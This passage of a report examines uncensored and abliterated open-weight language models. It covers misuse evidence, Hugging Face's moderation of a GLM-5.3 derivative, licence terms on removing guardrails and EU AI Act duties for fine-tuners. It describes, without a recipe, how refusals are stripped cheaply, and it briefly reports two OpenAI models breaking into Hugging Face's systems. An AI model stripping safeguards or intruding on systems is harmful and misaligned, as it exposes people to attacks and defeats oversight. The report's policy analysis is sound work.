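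On models with known labels, this method was correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. Those labels came mostly from publishers' own descriptions, so the figures measure how well each method recovers what publishers say about their models. Tests on harmful prompts are better evidence that the classification reflects how models behave. In those tests, 84 models classified as uncensored complied with an average of 69.3% of the prompts, compared with 23.1% for 22 models classified as censored.

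Lin and colleagues' definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including both Zephyrs and the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had almost 20 million downloads. Their total therefore combines omission with stripping, in the terms used earlier, and it exaggerates the number of models that people have stripped of refusals if quoted as that number.

All of these counts largely omit erosion. A search would not identify a coding model such as Sushi-Coder, which scored 13.5 points lower on safety than its parent, because it has no safety note. Estimating how many such models exist would require testing a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi's sample comes closest, but they chose the models by hand.

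Visitors to Hugging Face get limited help recognizing even models whose safety behavior was removed deliberately. Only 16.5% of the models on Lin and colleagues' list carried the site's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label.

### Evidence of misuse

Lin and colleagues also looked for uncensored models in working products and on criminal forums. They examined 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation and identified the models behind 65 of them from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Fifty-two of those 65 used at least one openly published uncensored model.

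The researchers classed 43 of the 52 sites as offering malicious services. Of these, 37 provided explicit role-play, often sexual, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered explicit stories. Some sites offered more than one of these services. "Malicious" is debatable for much of this, since erotic fiction about adult characters is legal in many countries, but some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, which is far more serious.

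One role-play service with over 14,000 active users ran two Dolphin models under its own names, "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", so its customers would have had trouble finding the model cards. It is unclear whether the company added the alignment layer that the Dolphin 2.9 card recommends.

Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 to be malicious, of which 11 were for explicit role-play and three were for explicit stories. One of the role-play applications imitated Hitler and produced hateful text. Most of the other 215 were general tools for running a chatbot at home, and some processed documents or answered medical questions.

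There is less evidence from criminal forums. A search of three forums for the names of uncensored models found 32 relevant listings. Most advertised finished applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained to others how to set up their own. Some sellers said their products ran on GPT-J-6B, an early base model that had never had safety training, so at least part of this trade did not depend on removing a model's refusals.

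Lin and colleagues showed that people build and sell such services, but not how much harm the services cause, because they did not count victims or link particular crimes to particular models. It is also unclear how much the services depend on uncensored models, since 71% of the 52 websites also offered censored or closed models. A customer who wanted help with a scam might have got it from one of those, though probably after more refusals.

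Use on private computers is even harder to study, because the developer of a downloaded model can't see what users ask it. Michigan Public therefore had to rely on anecdotes. In one, a person in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. In another, a user of a cybercrime forum wanted a model that would help with scam calls, and someone recommended software for removing refusals. The report also describes legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. No source gives a reliable estimate of how common either kind of use is.

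## Hugging Face's content rules and the removal of a GLM-5.3 derivative

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models advertised as uncensored, and it lets most of them stay. Under its content policy, the company judges a model mainly by what it contains and what its publisher made it for. In early October 2026, the company removed a fine-tune that its publisher had marketed for offensive cyber use, but it left similar models online and did not explain why it treated them differently.

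### What the policy forbids

ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives platforms' terms, has tracked Hugging Face's content policy since May 2026 and recorded no change. Its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the security clauses, which ban "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, such as viruses and trojans. The same list prohibits cryptomining and offering people rewards for liking a repository.

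Other clauses, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, ban hate speech, harassment, terrorist content and any sexual content involving minors. They also ban sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent".

Hugging Face can remove a repository, disable access to it, or suspend the account. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that also lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories as machine learning advances, with consent "as a core value".

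Consent was already the central idea when Hugging Face rewrote its policy in June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that the rules address what users agree to see and how people agree to be represented. The company said it would intervene in disputes between users and repository owners "only when necessary".

Consent is a good test for a faked nude, because the person in the picture can say whether they agreed to it. It is much less helpful for a text model that explains how to build a weapon, because the user asked for the answer and the people it might hurt don't appear in it.

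The words "designed to" also suit a virus better than a language model, which has both harmful and harmless uses. If a coding fine-tune loses its refusals by accident, nobody has designed it to break into anything and its files contain no malware, so it seems to comply with the policy even if it will write ransomware for anyone who asks. On a strict reading, such a model does "generate malicious code", but Hugging Face evidently doesn't read the clause that way, or it would have had to remove most of the uncensored models on the site.

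### Does any rule ask for refusals?

None of the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes requires a model to refuse harmful requests in general, or a publisher to disclose that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, one clause comes close for two kinds of harm by requiring users, before uploading anything, to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

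This duty came from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which had warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from the hub and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. The regulator compared model hubs to app stores because both control distribution. eSafety (2025) announced in November that Hugging Face had changed its terms for all account holders and must now enforce the new duty whenever it learns of a breach. If the company fails to do so, the regulator can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

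Unlike the rest of the policy, the duty concerns what people could do with a model, whatever its publisher intended. Read literally, it covers text models too. Zephyr-7B-β complied with every request about child-related crimes in Xie and colleagues' test, and a publisher who uploaded a similar model today without checking it would have trouble showing that they had taken "appropriate steps", which the clause doesn't define. Keeping refusals on these two subjects and testing them would be an obvious way to comply, but there is no sign that Hugging Face asks publishers of text models to do either.

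The duty doesn't extend to hacking, weapons, fraud or suicide.

Hugging Face's closest rules on disclosure are those against deception. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) require that content not be "misleading", and its content policy bans "intentionally deceptive Content". A publisher who knowingly presents the parent model's refusal rate as the fine-tune's own would arguably break both rules, but one who never mentions refusals probably breaks neither. The terms also make users "solely responsible" for what they post and let the company remove it at its own discretion.

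### Labels, gates and flags

Hugging Face also gives publishers and users some optional tools, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* described in 2023.

A publisher can add the tag "not-for-all-audiences" to a model card. Visitors then have to click "View Content" in a pop-up to continue, unless they have turned the warning off in their settings. Hugging Face created the tag to spare people violent and sexual content they hadn't asked for. ConductAtlas points out that the tag is a disclosure tool, not a verified access control. It also doesn't show whether the model writes erotica, answers questions about explosives or does both. Lin and colleagues found that few uncensored models carry it.

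Gating is a stronger control. Users must log in and accept the publisher's conditions before they can download the files, which gives the publisher a list of who has the model. The publisher can also review each request by hand and refuse some. But the publisher normally decides whether to have a gate, and one who advertises "no restrictions" has little reason to want it. A gate also doesn't restrict access to compressed copies that other people upload without one.

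Any logged-in user can flag a model, which opens a discussion on the repository's community page. Hugging Face asks owners to make reasonable efforts to respond. If the community flags a model as high risk, the company considers four measures:

- making it less visible in the trending list and in feeds;
- asking the owner to gate it;
- asking the owner to make it private;
- disabling access.

Hugging Face staff do sometimes ask for safeguards. In *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space (an app hosted on the site) that several people had reported images users were uploading to it. The employee asked the owner to "put some guardrails in place" and warned of further action. Hugging Face has more leverage over a running app, because it can see and switch off an app on its own servers but has no control over a model that somebody has already downloaded.

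### The GLM-5.3 case

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is unusually good at hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Anthropic also found that a version with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in early October Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative that its publisher had labeled "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same publisher still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November and claimed that the model refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. An "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese open-weight model, also stayed up.

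Other publishers' models were at least as explicit as the one Hugging Face removed. One publisher had uploaded a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing working keyloggers, ransomware and brute-force attack tools.

| Model | Advertised as lacking refusals | Advertised for offensive cyber use | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed GLM-5.3 derivative | Yes | Yes | Removed |
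| Same publisher's other GLM-5.3 derivative | Yes | Not in its name | Online, behind a gate |
| Same publisher's Kimi K3.1 derivative | Yes | Not in its name | Online |
| Another publisher's GLM-5.3 derivative | Yes | Yes | Online |
| A third publisher's DeepSeek-V4.1 derivative | Yes | Yes | Online |

Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model branded for cyberattacks and not the others. The company did not respond.

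### What line the decision implies

Hugging Face can't be enforcing a ban on removing refusals, since every model in the table lacks them. The parent model's hacking ability can't be the deciding factor either, because GLM-5.3 and two other derivatives of it are still available.

The advertised purpose explains more. If Hugging Face removes models advertised for attacks, that would explain why the first publisher lost one model and kept the other two. It also fits the policy's wording, because a label such as "for offensive cyber" is good evidence of what a model was designed to do. But then the company should also have removed the last two models in the table, and the one whose publisher boasts of working ransomware looks like a clear violation of the clause on malicious code.

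Hugging Face most likely applies a rule about purpose, but mainly to models that someone has reported. The site hosts more than three million models and its policy relies heavily on flags, so one model could easily attract a complaint while a near-identical one did not. This is a guess. The company may instead have asked the first publisher to gate the surviving GLM-5.3 derivative as a compromise, or it may have been acting on a legal request.

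A publisher can comply with a rule about advertised purpose by deleting a few words from the model's name and uploading the same weights again. The model would be just as dangerous, and the people who download it would know less about it. The rule also puts publishers who describe their models frankly at the greatest risk of removal, which discourages disclosure on a site where most model cards already contain little information about safety.

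Still, there are good reasons not to ban every model that will help with hacking. Security testers write exploits for a living, with permission from the companies they test, and a model can't easily distinguish them from criminals. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used a Chinese open model in its response because the cybersecurity restrictions on closed models hindered its work, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*. This is a strong argument for making open models available to defenders, but a weaker one for abliterated models, since nothing in the account suggests that the company needed one.

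Experts disagree about what should be allowed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from distributing finished models to everybody. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how abliteration works, said he felt "a bit torn".

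Woodward's distinction seems right. A ready-made download mostly helps people who lack the skill to modify a very large model, since those who have it have other options. It is hard to say how much the download helps, because GLM-5.3 is too large to run on an ordinary home computer.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face handled a similar decision much more openly in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained the base model GPT-J-6B on several years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He named the model GPT-4chan, used it to run bots that wrote thousands of posts on the board, and published its weights on Hugging Face.

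Hugging Face at first left the model available, on the grounds that its card warned people clearly, but switched off the widget that let visitors try it in a browser. After an outcry from researchers, the company restricted access and then disabled downloads, but left the model's page up. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, explained the decisions in the page's public discussion and made clear that he disapproved of the experiment with the bots. By then people had downloaded the weights, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

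Fine-tuning GPT-4chan did not remove any refusals, because its base model, GPT-J, had never had safety training. Critics objected to the abusive text it had learned to write and to Kilcher's use of the model on unsuspecting people. Its model card was also fairly candid, though it listed a higher TruthfulQA score than GPT-3's.

The four measures in the 2023 newsletter closely resemble the steps Hugging Face had improvised for GPT-4chan. In 2026, as far as outsiders can tell, the company removed the GLM-5.3 derivative without trying lesser measures first, and publishers learned nothing about how to avoid having their own models removed.

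### Uneven enforcement on image models

Hugging Face has been inconsistent in enforcing its policy on sexual images made without consent, even though the policy is much clearer about these than about hacking and so should be easier to enforce.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that many of these models had moved to the hub after another site, Civitai, removed them. No Hugging Face rule explicitly forbids a model of a real person's likeness, and such a model produces sexual images only when asked. As with uncensored text models, the policy bans the harmful output but not the ability to produce it.

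Some cases are less open to interpretation. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models for making explicit deepfakes of celebrities. Transformer sent the company a list of links, but the accounts it had reviewed were still active at publication. A spokesperson said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report more.

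In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics (2026) described models and Spaces built specifically to "undress" a real person in a photograph. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that seven of the nine image-editing tools AI Forensics tested produced fake nudes without the need to bypass a safeguard. These tools fail the policy's test of purpose, and the Spaces were running on Hugging Face's site.

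In 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported an earlier case of uneven removal. Together, these cases make it more likely that the GLM-5.3 decision was a response to one complaint than the start of a new policy on hacking models.

### GitHub, Civitai and a Chinese hub

GitHub, the main site for sharing software, has a rule that goes further than Hugging Face's in one respect. It bans projects designed to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, as well as projects that only promote or suggest using AI tools for any of these. When judging a project, GitHub considers context, including how the project is configured and how its maker markets it.

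This lets GitHub act against a general-purpose tool because of how somebody promotes it, without having to prove what they designed it for. Developers can also see from the rule that marketing counts, whereas publishers on Hugging Face have to infer this from cases like GLM-5.3. But the rule covers only those three abuses and doesn't mention hacking. A developer could share an uncensored chatbot without breaking the rule, provided they didn't promote it for any of those abuses.

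Civitai, a site for sharing image models, has moved toward judging what a model can do. In 2024 it joined several large AI companies in child-safety commitments organized by the non-profit Thorn, which include minimizing the hosting of third-party models that generate child sexual abuse material, whatever the models' makers intended. In 2025 it also removed models of real people. A ban on such models is far easier to enforce than a rule about purpose because a moderator only has to recognize the person. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face show that one site acting alone has limited effect.

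Chinese hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope operate under China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI, which ban content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, along with violent and obscene material. The measures apply to services that generate content for the public in China, so they affect a hub that runs models for its visitors more directly than one that only stores weights. A fine-tune like Nous Research's Arete-27B, which drops the Chinese government's framing of political questions, would probably cause more trouble under these rules than it does on Hugging Face.

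### What the hub does scan for

Hugging Face does automatically check uploads for one danger, malicious code hidden in the files. Some common formats for model weights can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models containing code that identified the operating system and then opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the machine remotely.

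According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, the company Protect AI scans models on the hub for such code, and users can see the results before they download anything. A clean result means the scanner found nothing dangerous in the files. The scan doesn't test what the model will write, so a model that produces ransomware on request can pass.

The scans show that Hugging Face is willing to put an outside company's safety findings next to a publisher's own description. Doing the same for refusals would take more work, because a scanner can inspect a file without running the model, while counting refusals requires generating and judging hundreds of answers for every upload.

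### Nvidia's purchase

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the hub would remain open to "every model builder" and that using it would not require Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told CNBC that he and his fellow founders would stay and run an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, DW reported.

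The announcement doesn't mention the content policy or uncensored models. It mentions safety once, listing it with reliability and model evaluation as things Nvidia could help improve. The promise of openness doesn't show how the hub will treat uncensored models, because a hub can accept models from every developer and still remove some for what they do.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and let it hurt rivals.

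That question makes unexplained removals a bigger problem. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the hub, so it would be moderating its competitors' work under a policy that permits removing almost anything. If it removed a rival's model without giving a reason, as Hugging Face did with the GLM-5.3 derivative, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was about safety or commercial interest.

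## What licenses and the EU AI Act ask of a fine-tune's publisher

Hugging Face's rules largely allow publishers to upload a fine-tune that refuses less than its parent. The parent's license can be stricter, because it sets the conditions for modifying and sharing the weights. Meta's license for Llama 4 forbids intentionally removing safety measures. In 2025, Nvidia's license ended automatically if someone weakened a model's guardrails, but the 2026 successor has no such clause. The licenses of most popular models contain no condition of this kind. The EU AI Act places duties on almost no one who only fine-tunes a model.

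### Limits on use and limits on modification

A license can restrict how people use a model, for example by banning its use to write malware, or how they modify it, for example by banning the removal of its refusals. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) similarly distinguishes acceptable use policies, which govern users, from "model behavior policies", which developers implement through refusal training or filters.

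Suppose a publisher uploads a fine-tune that writes ransomware for anyone who asks, but the publisher never uses it to write any. If the license restricts only how the model is used, a person who requests ransomware breaks it, and the publisher probably doesn't. The publisher would break a license that restricts modification by fine-tuning the model this way, even before uploading it.

The table applies several licenses to the question a publisher would ask: may I publish a fine-tune that refuses less?

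| License | Removing refusals on purpose | Losing them by accident | Must derivatives carry the restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Allowed | Allowed | There are none |
| RAIL licenses (BLOOM, StarCoder 2) | Allowed | Allowed | Yes, the list of forbidden uses |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Forbidden, on the natural reading | Allowed | Yes |
| Nvidia, June 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | No |
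| Nvidia, April 2025 | Ends the license | Probably ends the license | No |
| Nvidia, October 2025 | Ends the license unless a similar guardrail replaces them | Probably the same | No |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | No |

### Apache 2.0, MIT and the newest Gemma

Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone modify a model and share or sell the result for any purpose, as long as they keep the license text and notices. Apache also requires a notice on changed files, but the notice doesn't have to describe the change. A publisher could remove every refusal from an Apache-licensed model, not mention it on the model card, and still comply with the license.

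Google used to set stricter terms for Gemma. The *Gemma Terms of Use* made a list of prohibited uses part of the agreement, and publishers could add their own terms to a derivative only if they did not conflict with Google's. Google then released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which *Gemma 4* (2026) praises for its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". This license gives Google no ground to object to the "OBLITERATED" version of Gemma 4 that somebody submitted to the UGI leaderboard.

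In August, Meta also released a model under Apache 2.0, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer for home computers (Hugging Face, 2026). Someone who finds the older Gemma or Llama terms inconvenient can now start from a newer model by the same company.

### What Meta's Llama terms forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants the right to modify the model but makes Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* part of the contract. One clause of that policy forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove" a model's safety measures or to enable functions that Meta has disabled. The clause dates back at least to Llama 3.2, from September 2024. It appears in Meta's *Use Policy* for that model, which the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also makes part of the contract.

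Because the clause includes the word "intentionally", it covers stripping refusals from a Llama instruct model but not eroding them through ordinary training. It also seems to allow omission, since a publisher who trains a Llama base model on helpfulness-only data removes no refusal training that Meta had added. Two fine-tunes could therefore comply with harmful requests equally often while only one of them violates the license.

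Meta seems to have a stronger argument than a publisher accused of stripping safety behavior. The clause's wording about disabled functions describes uncensoring fairly well, and the clause would do very little if it covered only acts that were already illegal. The publisher could respond that Meta put the clause in a list of ways to "violate the law or others' rights", that the license separately allows modification, and that an uncensored Llama made for crime novelists arguably violates nobody's rights.

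The policy also forbids people to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. No other license in the table comes as close to requiring a publisher to report weakened refusals. But because the clause covers only known dangers, a publisher who tests a fine-tune and finds that it answers 45% of harmful requests has something to disclose, while one who never tests it can honestly claim ignorance.

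Both rules extend to derivatives. Anyone who distributes a modified Llama must display "Built with Llama" and include a copy of the agreement, so the next person to modify the model receives the same terms. Meta may end the license of anyone who breaks these terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta does not license the multimodal models in Llama 4 to people or companies based in the European Union.

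The policy has no exception for research, so read literally, it forbids removing a Llama model's refusals even to study how they work. In a companion post, Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with use policies, which found that none of them gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

### RAIL licenses

Responsible AI licenses, or RAILs, include a list of forbidden uses. The research collaborations BigScience and BigCode chose them for BLOOM, a language model, and StarCoder 2, a coding model. Anyone who shares a derivative has to impose the same restrictions on its users.

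These are limits on use, so a publisher can train BLOOM to answer everything as long as the new license still forbids the listed uses. The approach suits a base model, which has no refusal training to protect, but it relies entirely on users to follow the license.

Klyman's survey shows how much such lists differ. The use policies of 30 developers contained 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only seven named weapons. If a publisher merged several models, the result could inherit a different list from each.

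### Nvidia's guardrail clause

The first version of Nvidia's open model license, released in June 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024), had no rule on guardrails. It encouraged but did not require people to take reasonable measures against harm and to inform users of a product's "nature and limitations".

The April 2025 license from NVIDIA (2025) was much stricter. It automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or reduced "the efficacy of" a safety guardrail in the model. Unlike Meta's clause, it applied regardless of intent, so a hobbyist whose harmless training data weakened some refusals could have lost the license without knowing it.

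That reading holds only if a learned refusal counts as a guardrail. It probably does, because the clause covers guardrails "contained in the Model", and the license defines the model to include its "learnt weights", which is where refusals are stored. However, the clause lists guardrails alongside encryption and digital rights management, which suggests a separate mechanism that someone could switch off.

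In October 2025 Nvidia added an exception, so that users who removed a guardrail lost their rights only if they did so "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025). A company that replaced a model's refusals with its own filter could keep its license, but a hobbyist who published the weights without a filter would have had trouble using the exception. This was roughly the replacement safety layer that Hartford's early Dolphin cards had advised, but Nvidia made it a condition of the license.

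Both 2025 versions of Nvidia's agreement let publishers release derivatives under "additional or different license terms" and required them to pass on the agreement only with the original model. Someone who fine-tuned a derivative might therefore never have seen the clause.

Nvidia soon stopped using it for its main language models. Neither the Nemotron license dated December 15, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) nor the general agreement released in April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) has a guardrail clause. The general agreement's grant of rights is irrevocable and ends only if the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its output.

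Nvidia has since moved from its own license to the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1, which covers Nemotron 3 Ultra and all Nemotron 3.5 models, according to Nvidia's Nemotron fact sheet (2026). The original version of OpenMDW, reproduced in SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0*, lets people deal in the model "without restriction". The only condition version 1.1 sets on distribution is keeping the license text and notices, according to *For Approval* on OSI's License-review list. Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW 1.1* reports that Nvidia also plans to use OpenMDW for future models in three other families. The article describes organizations looking for alternatives to restrictive and fragmented terms, which may be why Nvidia switched.

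A publisher still has to check which license text came with a particular model. NVIDIA did not move Nemotron 3 Nano and Super to OpenMDW, so they keep the December license. NVIDIA's separate *Community Model License* still forbids bypassing or weakening guardrails.

Publishing an unsafe derivative carries a financial risk even if the license has no guardrail clause. Nvidia's April 2026 agreement makes the user cover any third party's claim against Nvidia that arises from the user's distribution of the model or its derivatives. Llama 4's license has a similar term. If a fine-tune helped someone commit a crime and the victim sued the original developer, the fine-tune's publisher could have to pay the developer's costs. A company might worry more about that liability than about losing a free license.

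### What the most-downloaded models use

Chae and colleagues recorded the licenses of the 500 models whose cards they surveyed in January 2026.

| License or policy | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive license | 307 | 61.4% |
| of which Apache 2.0 | 223 | 44.6% |
| of which MIT | 63 | 12.6% |
| Card cites an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| of which in a custom license, such as Llama's | 89 | 17.8% |
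| of which Gemma's separate policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| No license stated | 75 | 15.0% |

The permissive total includes ten models under "Nvidia-open" licenses. If those models used the October 2025 license text, they were not fully permissive, because removing their guardrails could end the license. Leaving them out lowers the permissive share to 59.4%.

The 21.2% of models counted as having a use policy excludes Qwen models, because neither their model cards nor their license terms mention Alibaba's policy. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the share. Chae and colleagues were probably right to exclude them, since a publisher could read everything in the repository without learning that the policy exists.

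These figures predate Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. As people switch to newer models, the share with a use policy will probably fall.

### Could a developer enforce these terms?

A developer can enforce a license through copyright only if the weights are copyrightable. US copyright law protects works by human authors, but an automated training process sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues consider weights less likely than source code to qualify, though there is no settled precedent. If the weights are not protected, copying them does not infringe copyright, and the developer has to rely on a contract instead.

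A contract requires the user's agreement, or at least fair notice of the terms. Meta's license applies to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model. Someone who downloads Llama through a form on Meta's site has clearly agreed, but someone who downloads a compressed copy of a fine-tune from another account may have clicked nothing. They may not know that the model comes from Llama, since many model cards don't name the parent model. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been skeptical of terms that sit behind a hyperlink and users had no reason to notice. They cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 appeals court decision about a bookseller's website.

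A use policy can also conflict with the license it accompanies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not approve licenses that restrict fields of use. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, does not require the user to accept anything, and lists all its conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues conclude that these terms legally rule out a separate list of forbidden uses. If Alibaba objected to an uncensored Qwen model, the publisher could point to the Apache license.

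A permissive license label doesn't always cover everything in a model. DeepSeek applies the MIT license to its distilled models, which it made by training other companies' models on output from R1. Chae and colleagues point out that the original models' terms still apply. A publisher who removes refusals from a distilled model based on Llama therefore has to check Meta's license too.

Even if the license terms are valid, someone has to enforce them. A person harmed by a fine-tune is not a party to the license and so usually can't sue under it. The developer can sue, but it can't monitor how people use downloaded weights and would rarely recover its legal costs from a hobbyist. Klyman wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested the use restrictions in RAIL licenses in court, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. In a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, only three disclosed how they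 enforced their use policies.

No developer is known to have sued a publisher, or publicly ended a publisher's license, because a fine-tune refused too little. Meta has had many opportunities to do so. For example, in 2026 Han and Takahashi tested a Llama 3.2 model with its refusals removed, more than a year after Meta's policy had forbidden that kind of change. The model's card openly described the removal.

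Klyman argues that license terms can still discourage misuse without enforcement, because most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. This seems most likely for businesses whose lawyers read a license before a product launches, and least likely for anonymous accounts that specialize in uncensored models. A license breach could also support a request that a hub remove a model, but a formal copyright complaint would again depend on whether copyright protects the weights.

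### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and include giving documentation to businesses that build on the model. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or create images or video from text.

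The Act did not specify when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider, but the European Commission (2025) did so in guidelines published that July. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

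If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces it. According to the law firm Freshfields, that number is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider fine-tunes the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a model fine-tuned by its original provider counts as the same model, however much computing power the fine-tuning uses. Meta therefore remains responsible for its own further training of Llama, while a hobbyist who trains Llama further usually has no provider duties.

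### A worked example

The usual estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter per token:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Take a model with seven billion parameters whose developer trained it on two trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

A third of that is 2.8 × 10²². A publisher now runs one pass of DPO on 60,000 preference pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback. If each pair contains two answers of 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, the run processes 120 million tokens:

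6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸

The publisher has used 0.006% of the original compute. This figure leaves out the frozen reference model that DPO also has to run, which adds about a third to the publisher's compute but hardly matters this far below the threshold. Reaching the threshold of one third of the original compute would take about 333 million pairs, or more than 5,000 datasets the size of UltraFeedback.

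This base model falls just short of 10²³ operations, so the Commission would not normally treat it as general-purpose. A model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens would easily qualify, at 6.3 × 10²³ operations. But the threshold for modifiers rises with the compute used to train the parent, which puts a typical fine-tuner further from having any duties. For the 15-trillion-token model, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²³ operations, over 40,000 times what the DPO run used.

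In its guidelines, the Commission notes that few current modifications would reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third rule and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### Computing power is a poor measure of lost safety

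The compute threshold is a reasonable test of whether someone has built a substantially new model. Without a threshold, every student who trained a small adapter might have to prepare regulatory documentation. But it is much less useful for detecting whether a model has lost its refusals, because removing them can take very little computing power.

Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost most of its refusals after five passes over 100 harmless examples. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than 1/400 as many as the DPO run above. Some methods remove refusals by editing the weights directly, which takes even less compute.

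The legal question is whether computing power alone determines if a fine-tune's publisher becomes a provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as an "indicative rule of thumb" and significant change as the actual standard, and Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case assessment. On that view, a publisher who strips the refusals from a model that is very good at hacking could become a provider, because the change could significantly alter the model's systemic risk while using almost no computing power. The FAQ suggests otherwise, because it identifies the exceptional circumstances specifically with exceeding the threshold.

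The broader reading fits the guidelines' wording better, since presuming that changes above the one-third threshold are significant does not rule out significant changes below it. But a small publisher could reasonably rely on the FAQ. The best test of the broader reading would be an uncensored version of one of the largest open models, where systemic risk is already an issue, while an uncensored seven-billion-parameter model would be a weak case.

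Becoming a provider would not by itself require a publisher to restore the refusals. Orrick notes that a modifier's duties cover only the modification, and the FAQ describes those duties mainly as documentation. According to Chae and colleagues, the duty to give documentation to downstream businesses generally doesn't apply to models under free and open-source licenses, unless they carry systemic risk. A publisher who crossed the threshold with an ordinary Apache-licensed model could therefore be exempt from that duty.

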